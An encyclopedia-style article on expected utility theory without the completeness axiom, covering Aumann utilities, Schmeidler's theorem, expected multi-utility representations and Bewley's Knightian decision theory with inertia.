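# Expected utility without the completeness axiom

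## What the completeness axiom says and why it is doubted

Expected utility theory is the standard account of consistent choice among risky options in economics and decision theory. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible result and ranks options by their probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks risky options this way, even if they never think about utilities. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that, of any two options, the person regards at least one as at least as good as the other. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed the first systematic theory without it. Later authors extended that work to sets of utility functions and to choices with unknown probabilities.

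### Lotteries, preorders and the standard theorem

A lottery is a known probability distribution over prizes. If the prizes are tea, cocoa and coffee, a 75 percent chance of tea and a 25 percent chance of coffee is a lottery, and so is cocoa for certain. Mixing lotteries p and r in the proportion α means facing p with probability α and r otherwise. The result is also a lottery, written αp + (1−α)r.

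The theory describes a person's preferences by the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. This relation is a preorder if it is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r). The person strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. If both hold, the person is indifferent between p and q, and if neither holds, p and q are unranked. Completeness is the assumption that no two options are unranked.

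In a common modern form, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are these:

- Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Independence: for any p, q and r and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, keeps their ranking.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

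A preference relation satisfies all four exactly when there is a utility function u on the prizes such that p ≽ q if and only if the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. The only changes to u that preserve this property are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number.

The usual proof constructs the utility function. Let tea be the best prize and coffee the worst, with utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, a lottery that gives tea with some probability q, and coffee otherwise, is exactly as good as cocoa. The utility of cocoa is then q. Independence lets us replace every prize in a lottery with the equivalent lottery over tea and coffee, so the better of two lotteries is the one with the higher total chance of tea.

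The construction requires an exact break-even point for every prize, and Aumann doubted that people have one. His example was a person who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 25 percent chance of tea and a 75 percent chance of coffee, prefers the lottery when those chances are swapped, and will not specify the break-even point more precisely than that.

### Unranked options and indifference

In ordinary speech, "I have no preference" can mean either that a person is indifferent between two options or that they don't rank them. A slight improvement to one option, which philosophers call a sweetening, can distinguish the two cases. Suppose x⁺ is a version of x that the person strictly prefers to x. If they are indifferent between x and y, transitivity implies that they strictly prefer x⁺ to y, however small the improvement. If x and y are unranked, transitivity doesn't imply this, and x⁺ and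 y may be unranked too.

Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, mention two job candidates whose qualifications are so different that an entirely rational employer cannot compare them. If the first candidate then offers to start a week earlier, an employer who had judged the two exactly equal must favour the first, but one who could not compare them will probably still be unable to.

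Suppose that Aumann's cocoa drinker strictly prefers cocoa when the lottery's chance of tea is 0.4 or less, strictly prefers the lottery when that chance is 0.6 or more, and has no ranking in between. At 0.5, the lottery and cocoa are unranked. Raising the chance of tea to 0.51 makes the lottery strictly better than it was, but it is still unranked against cocoa. Raising it to 0.6 would make the drinker prefer the lottery. A sweetening that leaves the options unranked therefore rules out indifference, but one that produces a preference doesn't show whether the drinker was indifferent or had no ranking before, since a large enough improvement can produce a preference in either case.

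It also follows that we cannot treat unranked options as equals in further reasoning. The 0.5 lottery and the 0.51 lottery are both unranked against cocoa, yet the 0.51 lottery is strictly better than the 0.5 lottery. Indifference in a preorder is transitive, so an agent who was indifferent between cocoa and each lottery would also be indifferent between the two lotteries.

### The case against completeness, and the reply from choice

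Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, had doubts about the axiom themselves. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes a passage from the 1953 edition of their book that calls it "very dubious" whether an idealization that includes completeness is appropriate or even convenient. In the same book they sketched, but never developed, a utility made up of several numbers instead of one.

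Aumann granted that all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a demand of rationality. Some comparisons involve highly hypothetical situations that a person will never face and may feel unable to judge honestly. Others are too complex for intuition, and some can be made only roughly, like the one about cocoa.

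The appeal to complexity is probably the weakest of these, because a defender of the axiom can answer that the person would reach a ranking given more time, and that the theory describes someone who has had that time. This answer is less convincing for the cocoa drinker, who is familiar with the prizes and has nothing to calculate. It is hard to see why further thought must narrow the range of 0.4 to 0.6 to a single point.

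More thinking may not help a group rank its options. Let a household consist of Ann, whose utilities for tea, cocoa and coffee are 1, 0.4 and 0, and Ben, whose utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0. The household counts one lottery as at least as good as another when both members do. This unanimity rule gives a preorder, and it satisfies independence because Ann's and Ben's preferences each do. But when a lottery between tea and coffee gives a chance of tea between 0.4 and 0.6, Ann prefers the lottery and Ben prefers cocoa, so the household cannot rank the two. Its preferences between cocoa and these lotteries are exactly those of Aumann's cocoa drinker, although each member can rank every pair of lotteries. Majority voting would fill such gaps in a larger group, but it can produce cycles, which violate transitivity. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) add that the individuals whose preferences enter a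 social choice may themselves be unable to rank some alternatives, so gaps in a group's preferences can also come from gaps in its members' preferences.

Defenders of completeness usually start from choice. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held in the early twentieth century that people's choices are the only secure foundation for judgments about utility. On this view, the cocoa drinker's hesitation is irrelevant. If made to choose between cocoa and the lottery, the person will take one, and that option is by definition at least as good as the other. Completeness also has a practical benefit, because it makes preferences easier to infer from choices. As Danan (2005) observes in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, under completeness a person weakly prefers x to y if and only if the person selects x from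 the pair, apart from the usual difficulty of detecting indifference.

Observed choices cannot reveal an unranked pair in the revealed preference framework of Paul Samuelson and John Hicks, because the framework assumes completeness from the start. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates the framework with a consumer who takes 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges were equally affordable. The economist records a preference for the first bundle. Giarlotta and Watson similarly object that many psychology experiments obtain complete rankings by forcing their subjects to choose.

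Moreover, a definition of preference that guarantees completeness may violate transitivity. Suppose the cocoa drinker, when forced to choose, takes the 0.5 lottery over cocoa on Monday and cocoa over the 0.51 lottery on Tuesday. Neither choice goes against the person's preferences, which do not rank cocoa against either lottery. But an observer who infers a preference from each choice must conclude that the 0.5 lottery is at least as good as cocoa, and cocoa at least as good as the 0.51 lottery. By transitivity, the 0.5 lottery would then be at least as good as the 0.51 lottery, yet the person prefers the 0.51 lottery.

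The defender is right that if the person fills every gap by a fixed rule, always acting as though cocoa were worth 0.5, then the choices are those of someone with complete preferences, and assuming completeness does no harm in predicting them. But Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices from more varied menus can sometimes separate indifference from indecision. And not everyone accepts that preference is only a summary of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats its subject as being as much about beliefs, desires and how they cohere as about choice.

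### How continuity brings completeness back

A modeller who deletes completeness from the list of axioms has to look again at continuity. The version given above will not do, since it asserts the very break-even points that the cocoa drinker lacks. Two weaker versions are available:

- Closed continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.
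- Open continuity, which most authors call the Archimedean axiom: if p ≻ q, then for any lottery r there is some α strictly between 0 and 1 with αp + (1−α)r ≻ q. A small enough admixture of anything else leaves the strict preference standing.

In the standard theory, completeness and independence together make the two versions of continuity equivalent. Under completeness, p ≻ q means that q ≽ p fails, so the lotteries strictly better than q are all those outside the set of lotteries that q is at least as good as. If that set is closed (it contains its limit points), its complement is open (it contains a small neighbourhood of each of its points).

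Without completeness, closed and open continuity conflict, as the cocoa drinker shows. As the chance of tea rises from 0, cocoa is strictly better at first, and then the options become unranked. Suppose the border is at 0.4. Closed continuity requires cocoa to be at least as good as the lottery at exactly 0.4, because it is at least as good as every lottery with a slightly smaller chance of tea. The two can't be equally good, because any slightly better lottery would then be better than cocoa instead of unranked against it. So cocoa must be strictly better at 0.4. But any increase in the chance of tea, however small, removes that strict preference, which violates open continuity. If the options are instead unranked at 0.4, open continuity can hold but closed continuity fails.

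Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved the general result in an article of little more than a page. It has nothing to do with lotteries as such. A preorder is complete if all of the following hold:

1. The set of options is connected: it does not split into two non-empty, disjoint open sets.
2. For every option x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options that x is at least as good as are closed.
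3. For every option x, the set of options strictly better than x and the set of options strictly worse than x are open.
4. There is at least one strict preference.

The proof uses the fact that in a connected space a non-empty set that is both open and closed must be the whole space. Given a strict preference x ≻ y, the set of all z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z is open. It is also the set of all z with z ≽ y or x ≽ z, because anything exactly as good as y is strictly worse than x, and anything exactly as good as x is strictly better than y. The set is therefore closed too, so it is the whole space, and every option is strictly better than y or strictly worse than x.

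Now let v and w be unranked, and suppose v ≻ y (if x ≻ v instead, the same argument works with the order reversed). By the first step applied to v ≻ y, w is strictly better than y or strictly worse than v. Since v and w are unranked, w ≻ y. The set of all z strictly worse than both v and w is therefore open and contains y. It equals the set of all z with v ≽ z and w ≽ z, because if such a z were exactly as good as v, then w would be at least as good as v, and similarly with v and w swapped. The set is therefore also closed, so it must be the whole space. But then it contains v, which is impossible because v is not strictly worse than itself.

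The theorem needs both condition 1 and condition 4. If every option is at least as good as itself and nothing else, conditions 2 and 3 hold on any space of lotteries, yet no two different options are ranked. A finite list of jobs or candidates, each separate from the others, is not connected, so the theorem does not rule out gaps in the ranking of such a list. This exception does not extend to lotteries, which form a connected space because one can move from any lottery to any other by shifting the probabilities gradually.

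*Continuity and Completeness under Risk* (Dubra 2010) proves a version of Schmeidler's theorem for lotteries, using the usual axioms of expected utility. Suppose there are finitely many prizes, and ≽ is a preorder on the lotteries over them that satisfies independence and contains at least one strict preference. Then any two of the following imply the third: completeness, open continuity, and Herstein and Milnor's closed condition, which requires the set of α with αp + (1−α)q ≽ r to be closed for all p, q and r. With finitely many prizes and independence, Herstein and Milnor's condition is equivalent to closed continuity. The proof uses independence to turn these conditions on mixtures into Schmeidler's conditions 2 and 3, and then applies his theorem.

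Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, derive completeness from the two kinds of continuity and a weaker form of transitivity, without assuming independence. They regard completeness as a hidden assumption in the standard theory, much as independence was hidden in von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms until later economists identified it.

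Schmeidler's theorem shows that continuity, combined with transitivity, can have a very restrictive consequence for behaviour. This conflicts with a common view of continuity. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote Peter Wakker's description of such assumptions as "merely 'technical'", with no empirical content of their own, and indeed no finite set of observations could refute continuity.

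A theory of incomplete preferences over lotteries must therefore give up at least one kind of continuity, and giving up either leaves an oddity at the border. Galaabaatar and colleagues call preferences "fragile" when an arbitrarily small change can turn a strict preference into no ranking, as happens at 0.4 under closed continuity. They call preferences "flimsy" when options that are ranked all the way up to a limit become unranked at the limit. Neither oddity seems very alarming in the household example. At 0.4 Ann is indifferent and Ben prefers cocoa. If the household strictly prefers an option whenever one member does and the other doesn't object, it strictly prefers cocoa there, and its preferences are closed and fragile. If it strictly prefers an option only when both members do, and otherwise ranks only identical lotteries as equal, its preferences are open and flimsy.

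Most work on lotteries uses the closed version, including the theorems of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) and of Evren and Ok (2011). Truman Bewley uses the open version in his theory of choice with unknown probabilities, which starts from strict preference. Aumann thought the two versions "equally plausible" and assumed a condition weaker than either: if every mixture of x with y is strictly better than z, however small the share of x, then z is not strictly better than y.

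## Representing incomplete preferences over lotteries

### A single utility function

A single utility function cannot fully describe incomplete preferences, because its expected values rank every pair of lotteries, including pairs that the preferences leave unranked. Aumann therefore required only that a function u on the prizes have a higher expected value under p than under q if p ≻ q, and the same expected value under both if they are equally good. Later authors call such a function an Aumann utility. If u has a higher expected value under p than under q, then either p ≻ q or the two lotteries are incomparable.

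Ann and Ben's household has such a function, which gives tea 1, cocoa 0.5 and coffee 0. It respects every preference the two share, but it also values a lottery with a 0.55 chance of tea above cocoa, a pair the household does not rank. The same function is the ordinary utility function of a person with complete preferences who finds cocoa exactly as good as an even chance of tea or coffee. Someone who knows only the function therefore cannot recover the preferences. Equal values are also ambiguous. When the chance of tea is 0.5, the lottery and cocoa have the same value, but the person with complete preferences is indifferent between them, while the household does not rank them. Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, credit this observation to Majumdar and Sen (1976). The function is still useful for choosing, since a person who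 picks the option with the highest expected value never passes over one they strictly prefer.

Aumann proved that a preorder on lotteries over finitely many prizes has an Aumann utility if it satisfies independence and his weak continuity condition. Each strict preference p ≻ q gives a difference p − q, which lists the changes in the probabilities of the prizes. An Aumann utility must be positive at every such difference. The continuity condition ensures that the reverse of a strict difference is never a limit of strict differences, and in finitely many dimensions this is enough for an Aumann utility to exist.

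With infinitely many dimensions, an Aumann utility may not exist. Aumann's counterexample concerned infinite sequences of numbers, not lotteries, but McCarthy and colleagues found a type that works for lotteries. Take uncountably many prizes, ordered so that every prize has an immediate successor. Let p be at least as good as q when, for every prize z, p gives at least as high a chance of z or something earlier in the order. Each prize is then strictly better than all later ones, so an Aumann utility would have to leave a gap between the value of each prize and that of its successor. These gaps would not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. But there are only countably many rational numbers, so this preference has no Aumann utility.

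In 1964 Aumann reported that Theorem B of his article was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if either of two stronger continuity conditions replaces the original one. Theorem C needed a matching correction. A second corrigendum, in 2019, corrected what the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* call "a minor error". Aumann did not withdraw Theorem A, the existence result, in 1964. Herzberg (2009) used it in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* to construct utilities for preferences in which some outcomes are infinitely better than others.

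### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of a utility made up of several numbers can preserve the information that an Aumann utility loses. Aumann wrote that he did not see how to work the idea out. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did so with a set of utility functions and a requirement of unanimity. An expected multi-utility representation of ≽ is a set U of functions on the prizes such that

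p ≽ q exactly when every function u in U satisfies E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u),

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. The functions may belong to the members of a group, like Ann and Ben, or they may be different ways in which one person could value the prizes.

The theorem assumes that the prizes form a compact metric space, meaning that there is a distance between any two prizes and that every sequence of prizes has a subsequence converging to a prize in the space. Any finite set qualifies, and so does the set of all sums from 0 to 1,000 dollars. A preorder on the lotteries over such prizes satisfies independence and closed continuity if and only if it has an expected multi-utility representation by continuous functions. If the preorder is also complete, one function is enough.

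Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had already proved the result for finitely many prizes in a 1998 working paper, *Multiperson Utility*. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, credit both teams with the finite version. Shapley and Baucells worked with more general spaces than lotteries, but with infinitely many prizes, the functions in their representation need not be expected values of a utility defined on the prizes.

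For example, a cocoa drinker might have two utility functions. Both assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but the low function assigns 0.3 to cocoa and the high function assigns it 0.7. The table compares cocoa with lotteries between tea and coffee.

| Chance of tea | Higher under the low function | Higher under the high function | Preference | Higher under the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | cocoa | cocoa | cocoa | cocoa |
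| 0.3 | tie | cocoa | cocoa | cocoa |
| 0.5 | lottery | cocoa | unranked | tie |
| 0.7 | lottery | tie | lottery | lottery |
| 0.8 | lottery | lottery | lottery | lottery |

When the chance of tea is exactly 0.3, the drinker strictly prefers cocoa to the lottery, but the low function gives both the same value. The low function is therefore not an Aumann utility, and neither is the high one, which gives a tie at 0.7. Any function that gives tea 1, coffee 0 and cocoa a value strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 is an Aumann utility, including the average of the two, which gives cocoa 0.5.

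The same borders apply to more complicated comparisons. Let p be an even chance of tea or coffee, and let q give cocoa with probability 0.5, tea with probability 0.3 and coffee with probability 0.2. Both lotteries contain a 0.3 chance of tea and a 0.2 chance of coffee. In the remaining half, q gives cocoa, while p gives tea with probability 0.4 and coffee with probability 0.6. Since 0.4 lies between the borders, p and q are unranked.

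### How the proof works

Mixing and taking limits preserve inequalities between expected values, so any preorder with such a representation satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, which is harder, Dubra and colleagues study the differences between ranked lotteries, as Aumann and then Shapley and Baucells had done.

Their version of independence requires only that mixing preserve a ranking, so they first prove that removing a common part preserves it too. Suppose that ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r. Mixing both sides with p and, separately, with q, in suitable proportions, yields a ranking of the same form in which the shares of p and q are ⅔ instead of ½. Repeating the step raises the shares to ⅘, 8/9 and so on. In the limit r disappears, and closed continuity gives p ≽ q.

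Let C be the set of all differences λ(p − q) with λ > 0 and p ≽ q. Because common parts cancel, p ≽ q holds exactly when p − q is in C, so C determines the preferences. C is also a convex cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple and every sum of its members. For sums, suppose p ≽ q and p′ ≽ q′. Independence gives ½p + ½p′ ≽ ½q + ½p′ ≽ ½q + ½q′. The difference between the first and last lotteries is half the sum of p − q and p′ − q′, so C contains that sum.

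For the three drinks, C is a wedge in a plane, because the changes in the chances of tea and cocoa determine the change in the chance of coffee. One edge is the preference for cocoa over the lottery with a 0.3 chance of tea. The other is the preference for the lottery with a 0.7 chance of tea over cocoa. Every other ranking follows from these two. For example, adding them cancels cocoa and leaves a 0.4 increase in the chance of tea and an equal decrease in the chance of coffee, so the drinker must prefer tea to coffee. If the preferences were complete, the wedge would be a half-plane.

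The next step, and the most technical, is to prove that C is closed. In a convergent sequence of differences λ(p − q), the multiplier λ may grow without bound while p and q approach each other. Closed continuity would then imply only that some lottery is as good as itself. To avoid this, Dubra and colleagues remove whatever p and q have in common and rescale the remainders into two lotteries that do not overlap. This preserves the ranking and keeps the new multipliers bounded. Since the prize space is compact, the new lotteries and multipliers have convergent subsequences. By closed continuity, the ranking also holds for the limiting lotteries, so the limit of the differences is in C. The Krein–Šmulian theorem then shows that containing the limits of such sequences is enough for C to be closed.

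Finally, suppose that p ≽ q fails, so that p − q lies outside C. Because C is a closed convex cone, a hyperplane through the origin can separate p − q from it. This hyperplane corresponds to a continuous utility function v whose expected value never contradicts a ranking in ≽ but is lower under p than under q. If U is the set of all continuous functions whose expected values never contradict a ranking in ≽, then unanimity in U holds exactly when p ≽ q does. In the drinks example, cocoa is not at least as good as a lottery with a 0.31 chance of tea, because the low function gives cocoa only 0.3.

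### Uniqueness and the return to one function

Many different sets can represent the same preferences. Adding to U any constant function, any positive multiple or sum of its members, or any limit of these does not change which comparisons are unanimous. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations generate the same set from both. When U has a single non-constant function, this is the usual uniqueness result, in which only the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary. In the drinks example, if we fix tea at 1 and coffee at 0, the functions in the largest representing set give cocoa every value from 0.3 to 0.7. The preferences determine these two endpoints but not how many functions a representing set has between them.

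The representation also yields an Aumann utility. In the drinks example an average was enough. If U is infinite, choose a sequence v₁, v₂, … in U that comes arbitrarily close to every member of U, and add its terms with shrinking weights:

w = Σ 2⁻ⁿ vₙ / (1 + ‖vₙ‖),

where ‖vₙ‖ is the largest absolute value that vₙ takes. If p ≻ q, no term has a lower expected value under p, and at least one has a higher one, so w also has a higher expected value under p. An Aumann utility therefore exists for any compact metric prize space, finite or not. Aumann's pessimism about infinite cases was probably excessive, although the price is a stronger continuity condition than his.

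Sets of utilities also make it possible to extend results about complete preferences to incomplete ones. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all have complete expected utility preferences, and society prefers whatever every individual prefers, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Danan and colleagues show that when preferences are incomplete, under a technical condition, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of functions, one taken from each individual's set. Society's preferences may be more complete than any individual's, if it uses a single weighted sum, or less complete, as in Ann and Ben's household.

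### Preorders on other kinds of options

Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, study sets of utility functions for preorders in general, not only those over lotteries. They find the requirements for a representation "surprisingly weak" unless the set of functions has to be finite. If the functions need not be continuous, every preorder has a representation. To construct one, let u_x(y) be 1 if y ≽ x and 0 otherwise, for each option x.

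Suppose that y ≽ z. If z ≽ x, then y ≽ x by transitivity, so u_x(y) ≥ u_x(z) for every x. Conversely, suppose that this inequality holds for every x, and take x = z. Since z ≽ z, u_z(z) is 1, so u_z(y) must also be 1, which means that y ≽ z.

These functions jump between 0 and 1, but each is upper semicontinuous if the set of options at least as good as x is closed for every x. This means that if a function equals 1 at infinitely many terms of a convergent sequence of options, it also equals 1 at the limit. A representation by continuous functions requires the analogue of closed continuity. This condition is also sufficient on a compact metric space, but McCarthy and colleagues point out that it is not sufficient on some other spaces.

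The construction also works for lotteries, but u_x is then a function of whole lotteries and not an expected value. Dubra and colleagues show that expected values are enough to represent the preferences under independence and closed continuity.

If it need not be an expected value, a single function that respects indifference and strict preference may exist even when preferences are not transitive. Gorno and Monteiro, in a version of their paper revised in August 2026, give the exact conditions. On a countable set, such a function exists if and only if no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict preference leads from an option back to itself. On larger sets, they add a condition that generalizes Gérard Debreu's 1954 condition for complete preferences. Complete preferences can fail this added condition. For example, a person who ranks the points of a square by horizontal position,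 and uses vertical position only to break ties, has complete preferences but no such function.

*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) extends the geometry of cones to options without probabilities by treating the replacement of one option by another as a formal difference. The admissible utility functions again form a cone. When there are finitely many options, finitely many linear inequalities describe this cone, so a computer can check them by linear programming. The result is mostly a restatement, because a formal difference between two options lies in Aryal's cone only if a chain of preferences already connects them. The cone therefore adds no rankings to the preorder.

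### Weaker assumptions

With infinitely many prizes, Herstein and Milnor's condition can be weaker than closed continuity. McCarthy and colleagues show that this condition and independence still guarantee a representation whenever the space of lotteries has countable dimension, as it does when there are countably many prizes and each lottery involves only finitely many of them. But in every space of uncountable dimension, some preorder satisfies both axioms and has no representation. Lotteries over an infinite compact space have uncountable dimension, so Herstein and Milnor's condition cannot replace closed continuity in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues.

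Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes and uses a condition on convergent sequences of lotteries. Here again, a representation always exists if the set of prizes is countable, but can fail to exist if it is uncountable. This answers a question that Dubra and colleagues left open.

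An extra axiom, which McCarthy and colleagues call countable domination, can restore the representation in the uncountable case. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that the difference in value within any ranked pair is at most a finite multiple of the difference within some pair on the list. In the drinks example, the single pair of tea over coffee is enough. Under both functions, the difference between cocoa and the lottery with a 0.3 chance of tea is at most 0.4 times the difference between tea and coffee. Requiring a single dominating pair is equivalent to properness, an assumption Shapley and Baucells made. Dubra and colleagues had objected that it was hard to see which axiom about preferences would justify properness, and this equivalence provides one.

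A different refinement restricts the set to Aumann utilities. Evren (2014) points out in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations* that the theorem of Dubra and colleagues typically yields some functions that do not respect strict preference, like the low and high functions for cocoa. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proved that Aumann utilities are enough under the same axioms. The idea is to take one Aumann utility w and replace each u in the set with all the mixtures (1 − ε)u + εw, with ε between 0 and 1. Every mixture respects strict preference, and the mixtures approach u as ε shrinks, which preserves the original borders.

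In the drinks example, the new set gives cocoa every value strictly between 0.3 and 0.7. No finite set of Aumann utilities can represent these preferences, because its lowest value for cocoa would be above 0.3, and the border would move from 0.3 to that value. With uncountably many dimensions, even an infinite set may not exist. For example, the uncountable order of prizes described above has an expected multi-utility representation but no Aumann utility.

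Hara, Ok and Riella (2015, published 2019) also give up transitivity in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*. They prove that any reflexive relation on lotteries that satisfies independence can be represented by a collection of coalitions, which are sets of utility functions. Here p ≽ q holds exactly when every coalition contains at least one function whose expected value is at least as high under p as under q.

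The low and high functions for cocoa can describe either a gap in the ranking or an indifference that is not transitive, depending on how they are grouped into coalitions. If each forms a coalition of one, the result is the incomplete preorder in the table. If they form one coalition together, p ≽ q requires only that one of them rank p at least as high as q. Cocoa then counts as just as good as every lottery with a chance of tea from 0.3 to 0.7, even though some of those lotteries are strictly better than others, so the preferences are complete but not transitive.

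Majority voting among three people also fits the scheme, with every pair of voters as a coalition. Any two of these pairs share a member, and Hara and colleagues show that this property corresponds to completeness when preferences are continuous. If preferences are continuous and transitive, every coalition can consist of one function, which gives the theorem of Dubra and colleagues.

Hara and colleagues use their theorem to study preference reversals, in which a person strictly prefers one money lottery to another but would sell the preferred one for less. They show that complete, continuous preferences that satisfy independence can produce reversals even if strict preference has no cycles, but not if it is transitive. An experimenter who infers preferences from selling prices is therefore assuming more than the absence of cycles.

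## Representing incomplete preferences when probabilities are unknown

A lottery has known probabilities, but an election or a new technology does not. The economist Frank Knight distinguished the two cases in 1921. *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets* (Chambers and Melkonyan, 2018) explains that Knight used "risk" for randomness that people can measure by theory, experience or statistics, and "uncertainty" for randomness about which they have only their own estimates. In Knight's theory, profit is the reward for bearing uncertainty, not risk.

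Knight's distinction makes no difference to choice in the standard theories of Savage (1954) and of Anscombe and Aumann (1963). Both show that a person whose complete preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as though they assigned a single probability to each event. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) proposed to express the distinction by removing completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's version and adding an assumption called inertia.

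### Acts and sets of priors

In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, an act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world. For example, an act might give an even chance of 10 or 20 dollars if the Republicans win the next US presidential election, and 5 dollars for certain if they lose. The probabilities within each lottery are known, but the probability of a Republican victory is not. We mix two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so the theory of lotteries is the special case in which all acts are constant.

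Bewley's theorem concerns strict preference and finitely many states. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, proved a version for preorders and any number of states. They assume a preorder on acts with at least one strict preference, together with independence and Herstein and Milnor's closed condition, both now applied to acts. They also need two new axioms:

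- Monotonicity: if f gives a lottery at least as good as g's in every state, then f ≽ g.
- Completeness for constant acts: the person can rank any two lotteries.

A preference relation satisfies all of these if and only if there are a non-constant utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of priors such that

f ≽ g if and only if Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in C,

where the sums run over the states s, and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in s. With infinitely many states, integrals replace the sums. The preferences determine C uniquely, and u up to its zero and unit. They are complete exactly when C contains a single prior.

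With finitely many states, the proof resembles the one for sets of utility functions. Completeness for constant acts yields an ordinary utility function for lotteries, which turns each act into a list of utilities, one per state. The differences between the lists for ranked acts again form a closed convex cone, but a separating hyperplane now gives a weight to each state instead of a utility to each prize. The cone contains every list of non-negative numbers by monotonicity, so no weight is negative. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities.

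Suppose a person's utility is linear in money and their priors give an event E every probability p from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet that wins 10 dollars if E happens and loses 10 otherwise has an expected value of 20p − 10, which ranges from −2 to 2. The person therefore ranks neither this bet nor the reverse bet, which wins if E does not happen, against doing nothing. A person with a single prior would strictly prefer one of the two bets to doing nothing, unless p were exactly 0.5. A bet that wins 15 dollars if E happens and loses 8 otherwise has an expected value of 23p − 8, which ranges from 1.2 to 5.8, so the person with the range of priors strictly prefers it to doing nothing.

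The two versions of the theorem give different results for a bet that wins 15 or loses 10. The bet's expected utility is 0 at p = 0.4 and positive at every other prior. In the version for preorders, the person strictly prefers this bet to doing nothing. In Bewley's version, strict preference requires a higher expected utility under every prior, so the bet and doing nothing are unranked.

The theorem does not specify which priors a person should have. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) derived sets of priors for a linear regression with normally distributed errors. Each degree of uncertainty aversion corresponds to a set of priors centred on a uniform one. After the data are observed, the set of posterior means has the same properties as an ordinary confidence region. Someone must still choose the degree of aversion, just as a statistician must choose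 a confidence level.

### Inertia and the status quo

Preferences alone do not determine what the person does when offered the 10-dollar bet. Under inertia, the person gives up the status quo only for an alternative they strictly prefer to it. If the status quo is not betting, they refuse both the 10-dollar bet and its reverse, but accept the bet that wins 15 or loses 8.

Inertia is a separate assumption about behaviour, since someone with the same preferences could accept the 10-dollar bet without acting against any of them. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper (2000), explains that Bewley added inertia because a person with incomplete preferences might otherwise make a series of inconsistent decisions. For example, they might pay 1 dollar for the 10-dollar bet and then give the bet away for nothing. Both 1 and 0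 lie within the bet's range of values, so neither exchange goes against a preference, but the person has lost a dollar for certain. Under inertia, they would refuse the first exchange.

But inertia can also lead a person to miss a certain gain. Consider a bet that wins $12 if E happens and loses $10 otherwise, and a second bet with the same stakes that wins if E does not happen. Each bet's expected value ranges from −$1.20 to $3.20, so each is unranked against doing nothing, but together they win $2 whatever happens. The person would accept the two as a package. If the offers come one at a time and the second is a surprise, a person who follows inertia refuses both.

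Inertia also doesn't determine which option the person chooses when several are better than the status quo, as the Reserve Bank paper points out. The person prefers the bet on E that wins 15 or loses 8 to doing nothing, and would also prefer a bet against E with the same stakes to doing nothing, but cannot rank the two bets. Chambers and Melkonyan combine inertia with a second assumption of Bewley's, maximality, which requires the person to choose an undominated option. Maximality excludes a bet on E that wins 14 or loses 8 if the one that wins 15 or loses 8 is available, but it permits either of the two original bets.

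The person's choice also depends on what counts as the status quo. They would refuse the 10-dollar bet if they did not hold it, but inertia would make them keep it if they already did. A reviewer of the journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), described the paper's central problem as making inertia precise and defending its rationality, and noted that Bewley gave three versions of it.

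Sometimes an institution supplies the status quo. Gilboa and colleagues compare incomplete preferences to criminal law, where a court convicts only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise returns the default verdict of not guilty. A civil court has no obvious default between the two parties, so it needs another way to decide. Someone who must choose between two new jobs because their old one is ending also has no obvious default and faces the same problem.

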